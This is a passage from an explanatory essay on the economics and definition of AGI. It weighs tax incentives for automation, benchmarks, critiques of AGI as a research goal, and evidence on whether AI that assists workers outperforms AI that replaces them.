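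Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, reports that by late October some investors were discussing a lower valuation of $1.5 to $1.7 trillion. This would reduce the revenue required, but only in proportion. For AI companies as a whole, Damodaran assumes a combined value of $5 trillion and thinks they would need yearly revenue of $5 trillion in ten years. That is more than the $3 trillion of wages implied by Acemoglu's estimate. If Acemoglu is right about how slowly firms will automate, today's valuations depend on AI companies earning a great deal of revenue from sources other than those wages.

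Anthropic also has large computing commitments, which Fried reports as $637 billion and Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. The contracts run for years and include minimum payments, but many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use of Claude. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but they spend less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it, so its sales to them could grow a lot. Better tools could bring some of that growth, but a customer that spent 5% of its expenses on AI would probably want to cut other costs.

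### Taxes make people more expensive than machines

American tax law gives Anthropic's customers another reason to prefer automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate on labour was between 25.5% and 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. This rate is so low partly because firms can deduct the cost of equipment early. In 2025 Congress permanently restored their right to deduct the full cost at once.

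With a tax gap this large, a firm can save money by automating a job that a person does more cheaply before tax. Suppose a task costs $100 before tax when a person does it and $110 when a machine does it. If the tax rates work like simple surcharges, the person costs the firm $125.50 and the machine $115.50. The firm saves $10 by choosing the machine, although the machine uses more of the economy's resources.

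AI complicates this slightly because most firms rent it. They deduct the fee from their profits as they would a salary, so the tax relief on equipment goes to the data centre's owner, who may pass some of it on through lower prices. The customer also saves payroll tax if it uses AI to employ fewer people than it otherwise would, but not if it uses AI to help its existing staff.

Tools for workers often require training, which the tax code treats less favourably than machinery. Conversable Economist (2026) mentions a proposal to treat the two equally. Some of the demand for replacing workers therefore comes from tax policy and would shrink if Congress changed the law. This doesn't explain why AI companies want AGI in particular, since a car factory faces the same taxes when it buys a robot.

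### Tests of a model working alone

AI companies also need to measure progress, and some of their best-known tests check whether a model can do a worker's task by itself. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert on just under half the tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

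Models do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on whole freelance projects. The best score in July 2026 was 16.1%. The difference between the two tests matters to anyone hoping to sell replacements for workers, because producing a good document from complete instructions is only part of most jobs.

Neither headline score measures how well a person works with the model. Researchers have practical reasons for leaving people out, because human participants are slow and expensive, and the results depend on who takes part. But this means that making the model better at explaining its reasoning or handing over unfinished work doesn't raise a developer's score.

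But a benchmark doesn't prove that its makers want to replace workers. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, also organised the November statement against Anthropic. A model that can do a task alone may also be a better assistant. OpenAI's GDPval study estimated how much time and money experts could save by checking and correcting a model's work.

The training data that companies collect also favour replacement. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers to help train its AI to build financial models. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents. A model can learn to do a job from recordings of people doing it, but it learns much less about how to help those people, because the recordings contain no examples of an assistant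 helping them.

### When a contract defined AGI as profit

The reported $100 billion definition of AGI in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is weaker evidence than it seems that these companies care mainly about money. Microsoft was due to lose access to OpenAI's new technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so it wanted to be sure that OpenAI couldn't declare AGI too soon. They therefore tied the term to the profits that early investors were entitled to.

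The definition also didn't require OpenAI to replace workers. OpenAI could in principle have earned the $100 billion from advertising, or from an assistant that made every office worker more productive. The definition is evidence that investors wanted their return before the mission took priority, not that they wanted to automate jobs.

The companies have since abandoned this arrangement. An agreement of October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, and let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed the declaration. The terms changed again in April 2026, and OpenAI now pays Microsoft a capped share of its revenue until 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. OpenAI therefore has much less to gain financially from declaring AGI, but it still has the same incentive to sell AI that does people's work.

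### Automating the AI researchers

AI companies also want to automate their own research. This is OpenAI's first goal, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as making it the core of Anthropic's business plan.

Saving on salaries is unlikely to be the main motive. Anthropic had only 5,300 employees at the end of September, and Fried puts its revenue per employee at $6.6 million. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), computing and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025.

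If AI can run research experiments day and night, an AI company can release a better model sooner and charge more for it until its rivals catch up. Because each company expects its competitors to automate research, it has a reason to do the same even if it worries about losing control of the result. Equal taxes on people and machines wouldn't remove this incentive. Automating research also helps companies build products they can sell, since an agent that can manage a long research project unsupervised has many of the skills needed to manage a customer's project.

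### Why Acemoglu thinks the industry prefers automation

Acemoglu thinks that the industry's enthusiasm for automation goes beyond what makes economic sense. His essay appeared in July 2026 in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*. The Chinese website Huxiu, which republished it in translation, summarises his explanation as four drivers:

- Large technology companies already make their money from selling software and advertising.
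- A few companies dominate the market and hold back newcomers.
- The industry has an ideological attachment to AGI and superhuman machines.
- Its leaders underestimate what human workers can do.

The business model favours general products because they are easier to sell to everyone. A good tool for electricians requires detailed knowledge of their work, and a company that earns billions from search advertising may not find that market worth pursuing. Fortune (2026) reports that Acemoglu sees today's largest AI companies as "extractive", with concentrated ownership and a business that gathers data and attention on a huge scale.

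His own experience with speech recognition illustrates how market concentration can hurt a useful tool. He began using Dragon NaturallySpeaking in 1997, after an injury left him unable to type, and found it about 95% accurate. A series of companies then bought the business, most recently Microsoft in 2022. Acemoglu thinks the PC version is only slightly better than it was in 2000, despite huge progress in the underlying technology.

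Large companies do build tools that help workers when those workers' time is expensive. Dragon's owner, for example, neglected consumers because it was moving into products for hospitals and businesses, and hospitals were willing to pay for a program that types up doctors' notes.

Acemoglu's position has some tension in it. He told MIT Technology Review that marketing agents as replacements for people is "just a losing proposition". If so, companies that sell better tools for workers should eventually win customers from those that sell replacements, and choosing replacement for ideological reasons would be an expensive mistake. To explain why companies still pursue it, he has to argue that the dominant ones face too little competition to lose customers over it, or that taxes make replacement profitable for a firm even when it is wasteful for society. The tax explanation is easier to check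 because tax rates are published. Ideology and a low opinion of workers are plausible motives, but their effect on what a company builds is hard to measure.

### Do customers want replacements?

Customers already spend a lot on AI that people use at work. Parekh attributes Anthropic's growth largely to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which have sold well to programmers and businesses. A programmer can give Claude Code a task, inspect the result and decide what to do next. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, and computing cost 48 cents for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 at the start of 2025. An AI company can evidently make money before it has a product that replaces whole occupations. But we can't tell from revenue figures how many of these customers used the tools to avoid hiring, and Brunicki describes Claude's coding as replacing human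 work from start to finish.

Some firms that tried replacement have regretted it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later, its chief executive said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts in August 2025 after a new voice bot failed to reduce the workload as the bank had expected.

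These cases show that salary savings can be a misleading measure of success. A bot that answers most calls may leave the difficult ones to a smaller staff, and payroll figures don't include dissatisfied customers. Acemoglu makes a similar point about speech recognition, where even a 1% error rate can force the user to proofread everything, because a single error can change the meaning of a sentence. If somebody has to check all of an AI system's work, the employer saves much less than the replaced worker's salary.

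However, both firms were using much weaker AI than they could buy today, and Klarna kept its assistant while it recruited. More reliable models would remove some of the reasons for bringing people back. They would also be more valuable as help for workers, so a firm's choice between replacing workers and helping them would depend increasingly on whether it could sell more work or only wanted the same work at lower cost.

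## Is AGI clear enough to guide research?

A good research goal helps people choose what to work on and recognise when they have succeeded. Sixteen researchers from universities, companies and non-profits argue that AGI does this badly. They presented their position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. They use "north-star goal" to mean a single aim that guides a whole field. Much of their case still holds, but parts of it need revising because AI has improved so much since then.

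### Six traps

The authors describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals. They think AGI makes these problems worse, but they don't claim that it created them. The lead author, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, stresses this about bad science in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*

An "illusion of consensus" occurs when people use the same word and wrongly assume they want the same thing. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) gives an example from a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They first defined AGI as a system that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, but better. After several revisions, they settled on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that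 this definition would include calculators and automated telephone switchboards.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that people discuss AGI as though they had already settled what it is and why they want it. They don't insist that every research topic needs an agreed definition. People also disagree about what privacy means, and that disagreement helps the concept adapt to new technology.

The paper's next trap is "supercharging bad science". If nobody specifies in advance what would count as progress toward AGI, almost any result can count. For example, one group of researchers took a model's ability to link objects to their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". A vague goal also makes it easier to confuse engineering with science. Salvaggio compares this to testing a bridge. An engineer can show that the bridge is sound by loading it with weight, but the test doesn't confirm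 a theory that bridges understand gravity.

"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a political or ethical choice as a technical one. One example is "universal intelligence", a mathematical definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that rates a machine by how well it achieves goals across many environments. Although the formula looks neutral, any definition of intelligence, like any definition of health, involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Salvaggio contrasts asking how AI could help people decide how to share resources with building an AI clever enough to share them out for us. An engineer might well consider the second approach more advanced, even though it takes the decision away from voters.

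In a "goal lottery", a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives, even though its merits don't justify it. Researchers neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, for decades while the industry focused on hand-written expert systems. Neural networks took off in the 2010s partly because chips good at parallel processing happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think OpenAI's definition of AGI has a similar weakness, because it reduces scientific and social questions to economic value.

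Developers take on "generality debt" when they rely on a tool being flexible and put off deciding what it is for. The term comes from technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves later by taking a shortcut now. Salvaggio's example is the experts who favour using more energy now in the hope that AGI will lead to a solution to the climate crisis. Generality also makes testing harder, because engineers normally test a machine under its standard operating conditions, and a machine meant for any environment has no such conditions. Even the word "general" is unclear. One paper lists eight meanings, including the variety of a system's tasks and its performance on unfamiliar data.

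Finally, "normalized exclusion" means that the people and experts with a stake in AI have little say in its goals. Trade unions have contributed little to discussions of AGI, although its builders expect it to transform work. Other disciplines are missing too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the literature on human intelligence tests, which defines the term. The cost of computing also limits who can take part, since even the best universities have a fraction of the computing power available to large companies.

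### Specific goals, and more of them

The paper recommends that researchers state their goals much more specifically and pursue many of them at once. For the radiology software described earlier, one specific goal would be "find more breast cancers without raising more false alarms". Computing power that now goes mostly to AGI could be spread across several such projects. The paper also recommends that more people help choose the goals, including users, experts in other fields and the workers who label training data.

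If the field must have one overall goal, the paper's sixteen authors propose "the support and benefit of human beings". This is at least as vague as AGI, and very close to OpenAI's mission. They reply that there are well-established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of particular people, such as patients. Margaret Mitchell, one of the sixteen, once worked for a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to assist people. A company like that can ask its users whether a product helps them, but nobody can ask all of humanity. So the broad goal is useful only once somebody has broken it down into specific ones.

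### Is the vagueness deliberate?

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that the definitions mostly suit the finances of the companies that write them or the beliefs of a fringe movement, and that promises of AGI help technology leaders raise money and avoid accountability. In their view, such promises helped motivate Stargate, the data-centre project announced at the White House in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed that year.

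OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft gives Hanna and Bender some support. The two companies wrote a precise definition of AGI when money depended on it, so their vagueness in public looks at least partly deliberate. But a term can be convenient for its promoters and still refer to something real. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words, which is technically defensible but a poor guide to what the systems can do, since they now prove theorems.

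They are more convincing about politics. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has suggested that AI can solve the state's traffic problems and homelessness, and believing this gives politicians an excuse to delay building housing.

### What AI researchers prefer

Critics of AGI often cite one result from a survey of researchers, published in a March 2025 report on the future of AI by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). As quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 77% of respondents prioritised "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23% "the direct pursuit of AGI".

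About two-thirds of the survey's 475 respondents were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and between 31% and 55% answered those on reasoning, robotics and public perceptions of AI. If AGI attracted similar interest, the 77% figure is based on answers from roughly 150 to 260 people.

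The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Hardly anyone favours unacceptable risks, and someone who wants AGI could easily choose the first option because they want it built safely. So the result doesn't show that 77% of researchers think AGI is too vague, or that they oppose building it. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that most respondents either didn't support halting AGI research or thought a halt would be unenforceable. Francesca Rossi, who led the survey as AAAI's president, told IBM's *Beyond big models* that people mean different things by AGI, and that if the term implies replacing people, AI should augment human intelligence instead.

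The same survey offers some evidence of a goal lottery. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report's chapter led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, 74% of those who answered agreed that hype drives the direction of AI research. But only 36% of respondents chose that topic, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to choose it. In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 5% of the answers concerned hype.

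### Can better definitions rescue the goal?

If AGI is too vague to guide research, one solution is to define it more carefully. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues divides each of its ten abilities into narrower ones and describes tasks that anyone can give a model by hand. Long-term memory storage, for example, includes remembering the gist of a story and continuing to follow a user's corrections without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which gives researchers a clear problem to work on. The test also shows progress, since GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and GPT-5 scored seven out of ten.

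Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, both helped create this test, so people who disagree about a great deal can evidently agree on a definition of AGI.

However, Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight. A system that scored 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would still earn nine points towards AGI, though it is hard to call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new. Any other weighting would also require judging which abilities matter, so a precise score doesn't make the goal neutral. The score also doesn't measure paid work, so a company could reach 100% and still fall short of OpenAI's goal. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which doesn't suggest that developers are using the score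 to direct their work.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Google DeepMind's levels, proposed by Morris and colleagues, with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks that earlier accounts had mixed together. They think the levels could also work like the standard levels of driving automation, with society deciding which specific risks each one should address. But they doubt better definitions will be enough, because much of AGI's appeal is that it offers the field one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think words like "intelligence" and "generality" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. This last argument is rather broad, since it applies equally well to "artificial intelligence", the name of their own field. They admit they can't rule out an approach that avoids the traps and keeps AGI as the goal.

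Loosely defined aims can also organise productive research. Medicine gets by without an agreed definition of health because most researchers work on particular diseases. DeepMind set out to solve intelligence and produced AlphaFold along the way. Salvaggio rightly answers that there are plenty of other ambitious problems to inspire scientists, but those problems might not have attracted the same money and talent. The example of medicine suggests that a vague aim does little harm as long as the people pursuing it also have specific goals that they could fail to meet.

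### What better models have changed

General-purpose models have improved greatly since early 2025. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that these models had reached human-level intelligence. They cited as evidence a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems proved in collaboration with leading mathematicians, and scientific hypotheses that experiments had confirmed. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem came seven months after the comment.

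This record weakens the charge of bad science more than it weakens the other charges. A computer can check a proof, and a reviewer can reject a freelance project, so these results don't depend on a generous interpretation of what the model did. But they are mainly evidence that the systems work, and explaining why they work or predicting where they will fail is a separate scientific problem.

Generality debt also looks less serious than it did. Developers built flexible models before deciding exactly what to use them for, and for many purposes this worked. The same kind of model now writes software and proves theorems. But a model that can do almost anything is still hard to test for every use, and AGI has not produced a solution to climate change that would justify the energy used to pursue it.

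The goal lottery is harder to judge. Luck with hardware may have helped the field choose large neural networks, but their results now justify much of the investment in them. We can't tell what the same money would have achieved if funders had spread it across many specific goals. Commercial incentives also still favour replacing workers.

Greater capability doesn't fix the presumption of neutrality or the exclusion of people with a stake in the outcome. A model's ability to prove a theorem is no reason to prefer one use of AI at work over another, and it gives unions no more influence over the choice. People now disagree about whether the field has already reached its goal, which suggests that the consensus on that goal is still an illusion.

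### Has AGI already arrived?

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as a combination of breadth and depth, without requiring a system to be perfect or do everything. They also mention a Turing test in March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, notes that this was much more often than they took the actual humans for human. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* called the *Nature* piece "rather excellent" and makes a similar claim in his own title, but with the qualifiers "jagged" and "operational".

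In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and two co-authors argue that Chen and colleagues confuse performance on individual tasks with intelligence, and that they can declare success only by redefining what AGI has historically meant. The first objection has become harder to defend as models succeed at a wider range of unfamiliar tasks. The second is partly right, but the historical meaning was never as settled as the objection implies, because the first people to use the term meant different things by it.

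This dependence on definitions makes AGI a poor end goal for research and makes predictions about it difficult to check. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Less than two years later, nobody can say whether they were right without first choosing a definition.

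## Does AI that assists people work as well as AI that replaces them?

The best-known alternative to pursuing AGI is to build AI that assists people. Supporters expect this to create more wealth than replacing workers would, and to leave workers better paid. Trials have found that AI makes many people more productive, but most of these trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. To find out whether assistance beats replacement, researchers also have to test the AI alone. In a large review of experiments that did so, people working with AI tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task than the people were.

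### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's case for assistance in "The Turing Trap" starts from the difference between substitutes and complements. A machine is a substitute for a worker if it can take her place, and a complement if it makes her work more valuable. A bulldozer complements its driver, so a builder will pay more for someone who can operate one than for someone with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers an hour, and demand for air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose.

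Workers a firm can't do without can insist on a share of what they produce and some say in how the firm runs. Brynjolfsson thinks much of this power comes from what people know, because an employer can't own the knowledge in someone's head, though it can own software that contains the same knowledge. He accepts that a fully automated economy could give everybody a good income, but people whose work nobody needed would be in a weak position if the machines' owners later decided to pay them less.

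Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value than automation in the end. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but they would still have treated their sick with incense and chanting. Most of the value economies have created since then comes from new goods and services, which also brought new work. He says 60% of people now have occupations that did not exist in 1940.

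Developers nevertheless like to copy human abilities, because a person doing a task proves that it is possible. Managers like to swap a machine into an existing task because they needn't reorganise anything around it and can easily measure the saving. Neither group bears all the harm from a lost job, some of which falls on the worker's family and town. Firms therefore have a reason to automate more than is good for society, and they would still have it if governments taxed labour and machines equally.

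The Daedalus example is a better argument against machines that imitate people than against AGI. Daedalus's machines could do only what Greeks of the time could already do, but today's models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. A system that could run its own laboratory might invent new medicines without assisting anyone. When Brynjolfsson was writing in 2022, it was easier to assume that new tasks would need people. His point about bargaining power doesn't depend on that assumption, and it gets stronger as machines improve.

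### The Turing Transformation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that whether a researcher aims to replace people or assist them tells us little about who will benefit, because automating one person's task can augment the work of many others. In their formal model, a firm needs equal amounts of two tasks, one that requires a rare skill and one that anyone can do, and there are more than two workers for every specialist. If AI takes over the skilled task cheaply enough, the specialists lose their pay premium, but everyone else can enter the trade and total pay rises.

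One of their examples is the London taxi. Drivers have to pass a test of the city's streets called the Knowledge, which takes most of them three or four years of study. A phone can now do the navigating. Suppose one driver in three has the Knowledge and earns £100 a day, while the other two would get lost, so they earn £50 a day in other jobs. Once they have a navigation app, all three can drive taxis, and competition reduces each driver's takings to £80 a day. Only the two without the Knowledge have to pay for the app.

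| | Driver with the Knowledge | Each of the other two | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | £100 | £50 | £200 |
| App costs £10 a day | £80 | £70 | £220 |
| App costs £30 a day | £80 | £50 | £180 |

If the app is cheap, workers as a group gain and their pay becomes more equal, even though its developers only meant to copy what a taxi driver knows. If the app company can charge £30, the two new drivers are no better off than in their old jobs, and the gains go to the company and the passengers. Agrawal and colleagues say they don't know whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to charge that much. If all three drivers already had the Knowledge, the app wouldn't bring anyone new into the trade, but an employer could still use it as a threat in pay negotiations.

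Taxi drivers' wages have fallen. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. That is good evidence that the technology opened the work to more people, but a count of drivers doesn't measure their hours or earnings.

Agrawal and colleagues also point out that technology that assists people can increase inequality. The personal computer and the internet came largely from the tradition of augmenting people. These technologies made educated workers more productive but displaced many bookkeepers and clerks, whose pay was nearer the middle of the income range.

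This is a good reply to anyone who wants to judge AI research by its intentions, but it only works if people still have something to do once AI has taken over the rare task. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that an AI that diagnoses illness could let nurses do much of what doctors do now. That would not hold if another AI could also do the nursing, and AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it would leave few tasks for people. Their argument therefore supports automating particular tasks much more than it supports full automation.

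### Can a technology be pro-worker?

In a working paper for America's National Bureau of Economic Research, also published by the Brookings Institution, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, classify technologies by what they do to the value of people's skills. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". Of their five kinds of technology, they consider only the last clearly pro-worker:

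- Labour-augmenting technology makes people better at tasks they already do.
- Capital-augmenting technology makes machines better at tasks they already do.
- Automating technology gives people's tasks to machines.
- Expertise-levelling technology lets less expert people do work that used to require an expert.
- Task-creating technology gives people new things to do, as fibre-optic cabling did for electricians.

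They illustrate the choice with aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They imagine two tools. An "automator" with cameras and heat sensors would guide an untrained person through each repair. An assistant would help a trained mechanic by analysing her photographs and test data, recommending checks, completing the paperwork and giving her simulated cases to practise on. Both tools would get the aircraft repaired, but the automator would make the mechanic's training almost worthless.

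The automator would affect mechanics roughly as the navigation app affected taxi drivers, but the untrained people it guided might welcome the work. Gans, one of the three economists who wrote "The Turing Transformation," therefore finds the definition of pro-worker AI paradoxical. Expertise is well paid partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads an ability widely will tend to make it less valuable. Mass education made reading and writing less valuable in this way, yet people don't generally call schools anti-worker.

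Gans is right that the term "pro-worker" obscures a choice between groups of workers. Acemoglu and his co-authors partly acknowledge this by describing the effects of expertise-levelling technology as mixed. But a government that wanted to fund pro-worker AI would still have to decide whether to favour existing mechanics or people who would like to become mechanics.

Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that AI can assist people usefully without being as reliable as it would need to be to replace them. An automated system has to be right almost all the time, because people won't tolerate a spreadsheet that makes up values. An imperfect tool, such as a stethoscope, can still be useful because an expert is using it. This advantage was large when models made frequent mistakes, but it shrinks as they become more reliable.

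### What building for assistance would require

A model that can do a whole job isn't automatically good at helping with it. The white box agents that Unger and Narayanan propose would show their working, but a model needs suitable data to learn to do that. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings, with none of the sketches or revisions, might produce another in the same style but couldn't explain how a painter makes one.

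Programming is the exception, because public code repositories record each change people made along the way. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without these repositories, in which coding agents learned to produce only finished programs in machine code, which people can't easily read. They think programmers would feel replaced by such agents, whereas many now feel that agents extend their abilities. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable public record. The records companies now collect to automate such work could also help train agents that explain themselves.

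Speed matters too, so Unger and Narayanan want models that respond fast enough for people to work with them in real time. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes every time you asked a question, you would stop having conversations and start delegating. Much of the industry is instead moving towards agents that work alone for hours.

The design of a product seems to change how people work with it. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, its programming agent. People asked for similar blog posts in both, but the median post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and a single human prompt in Claude Code. Users also delegated more in Claude Code when both products used the same model, so a better model can't be the whole explanation. But people who already want to delegate may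 choose Claude Code.

Agents also need to interrupt people at the right times. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares agents to children. One child wants a juice box opened and another has cut a finger, but both sound equally urgent. Hochstein, a software engineer, recalls that researchers studying human-machine teams wrote about this problem more than twenty years ago. They argued that a good machine partner must have some idea of what the people around it are doing and intend to do.

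A person who supervises agents all day may also become worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research from several fields that found long use of automation weakened people's critical thinking. Developers tell users to check an agent's output but give them very few ways to do so. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the supervisor's needs as at least as important as the agent's capability, and employers to adopt procedures that maintain people's skills.

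Unger and Narayanan call their proposed research directions tentative, and there is little evidence yet on whether agents built this way would outperform ordinary agents with a person checking the result. Showing every step could also make agents less effective if the best way for a machine to do a task is one that people can't follow.

### What trials of assistance have found

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the best-known field study. It followed 5,172 agents who provided technical support for business software, as their company introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant suggested replies to customers, which the agents could use or ignore. Agents with access resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents worked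 slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little.

This is probably because the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their methods on. Agrawal and colleagues treat this as an example of their Turing Transformation, because the AI automates the hard part, finding the right answer, and leaves the newer agents to communicate it well. In Acemoglu's terms the assistant is expertise-levelling, so it would not count as clearly pro-worker, even though it provides one of the strongest pieces of evidence for AI assistance. The best agents gained little from teaching it.

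The study didn't measure how the AI would have done without the agents. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but not negligible.

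In one of the experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who were better at a task than the AI seem to have known when to trust it, while people who were worse often overruled it when it was right.

These experiments used old AI, and most tested decision-making, which is where the losses occurred. People and AI together did better at creating things such as text and images. Hardly any of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, as most offices would. The results are still a warning for supporters of assistance, because as models improve, more decisions will resemble the hotel reviews, and asking a person to approve the AI's answer may then do more harm than good.

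Some newer trials are much larger but still don't test AI working alone. In one such trial, in Sweden, radiologists with AI found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it.

Anthropic's study of its own staff has the same limitation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts as agents spread. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters added much more code, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human-written code. But engineers were not randomly assigned to the groups, and keen programmers may have adopted agents just as they were about to write a lot of code.

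### How people use AI, and what they want from it

Anthropic's Economic Index divides conversations with Claude into automated and augmented use. A conversation counts as automated if the user asks for a finished result and gives little further input, or only passes back corrections. In 2025, Anthropic classified as automated 77% of business use through its programming interface and about 50% of use on its Claude.ai website. The difference is unsurprising because the interface lets a company's software call the model without anyone typing. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that the augmented share had risen slightly for both kinds of use.

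The June edition rates how many decisions users leave to Claude, but gives no overall split in its main text. It finds that users delegate more in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 kinds of output. In work matched to better-paid occupations, Claude produces more text per turn, but users also take about one and a half times as many turns, so the most valuable work on chat still seems to involve a lot of human effort.

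The Index is useful for following changes in how people use Claude, but none of these figures measures job losses. Use counts as automated even when someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which many people would call assistance. Fully automating a task can also free a worker for something better.

For the June edition, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding work. They were also more likely than others to say AI had made their skills more valuable, and they said they learned just as much. This seems to contradict Mitchell and colleagues, but people are poor judges of whether their own skills are fading, and Anthropic says it can't rule that out from its data. The sample is also unusual, since about 30% of respondents worked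 in computing and only 12% were women.

When asked what they hoped the economy would be like in ten years, over half the respondents described collaborating with AI on meaningful work. Just over half wanted AI to automate the tedious parts of their jobs, so many people evidently want both.

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about how they wanted AI to be used in 844 tasks. Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, even after thinking about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable things. In 45% of occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI.

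Shao and colleagues then matched these tasks with the products of start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor. About 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate. This suggests that investors pay limited attention to what workers want, though other people's wishes matter too. London's taxi drivers, for example, would presumably have opposed the navigation app, while their more numerous passengers would have favoured it.

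### When the person becomes the bottleneck

Amodei has described how AI might keep assisting people even if it does most of a job. Fortune (2026) quotes his argument that if AI does 90% of the work, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". Someone who used to spend one hour in ten on decisions could spend all ten on them and produce ten times as much. After that, a faster AI could raise her output only if it also took over some of the decisions.

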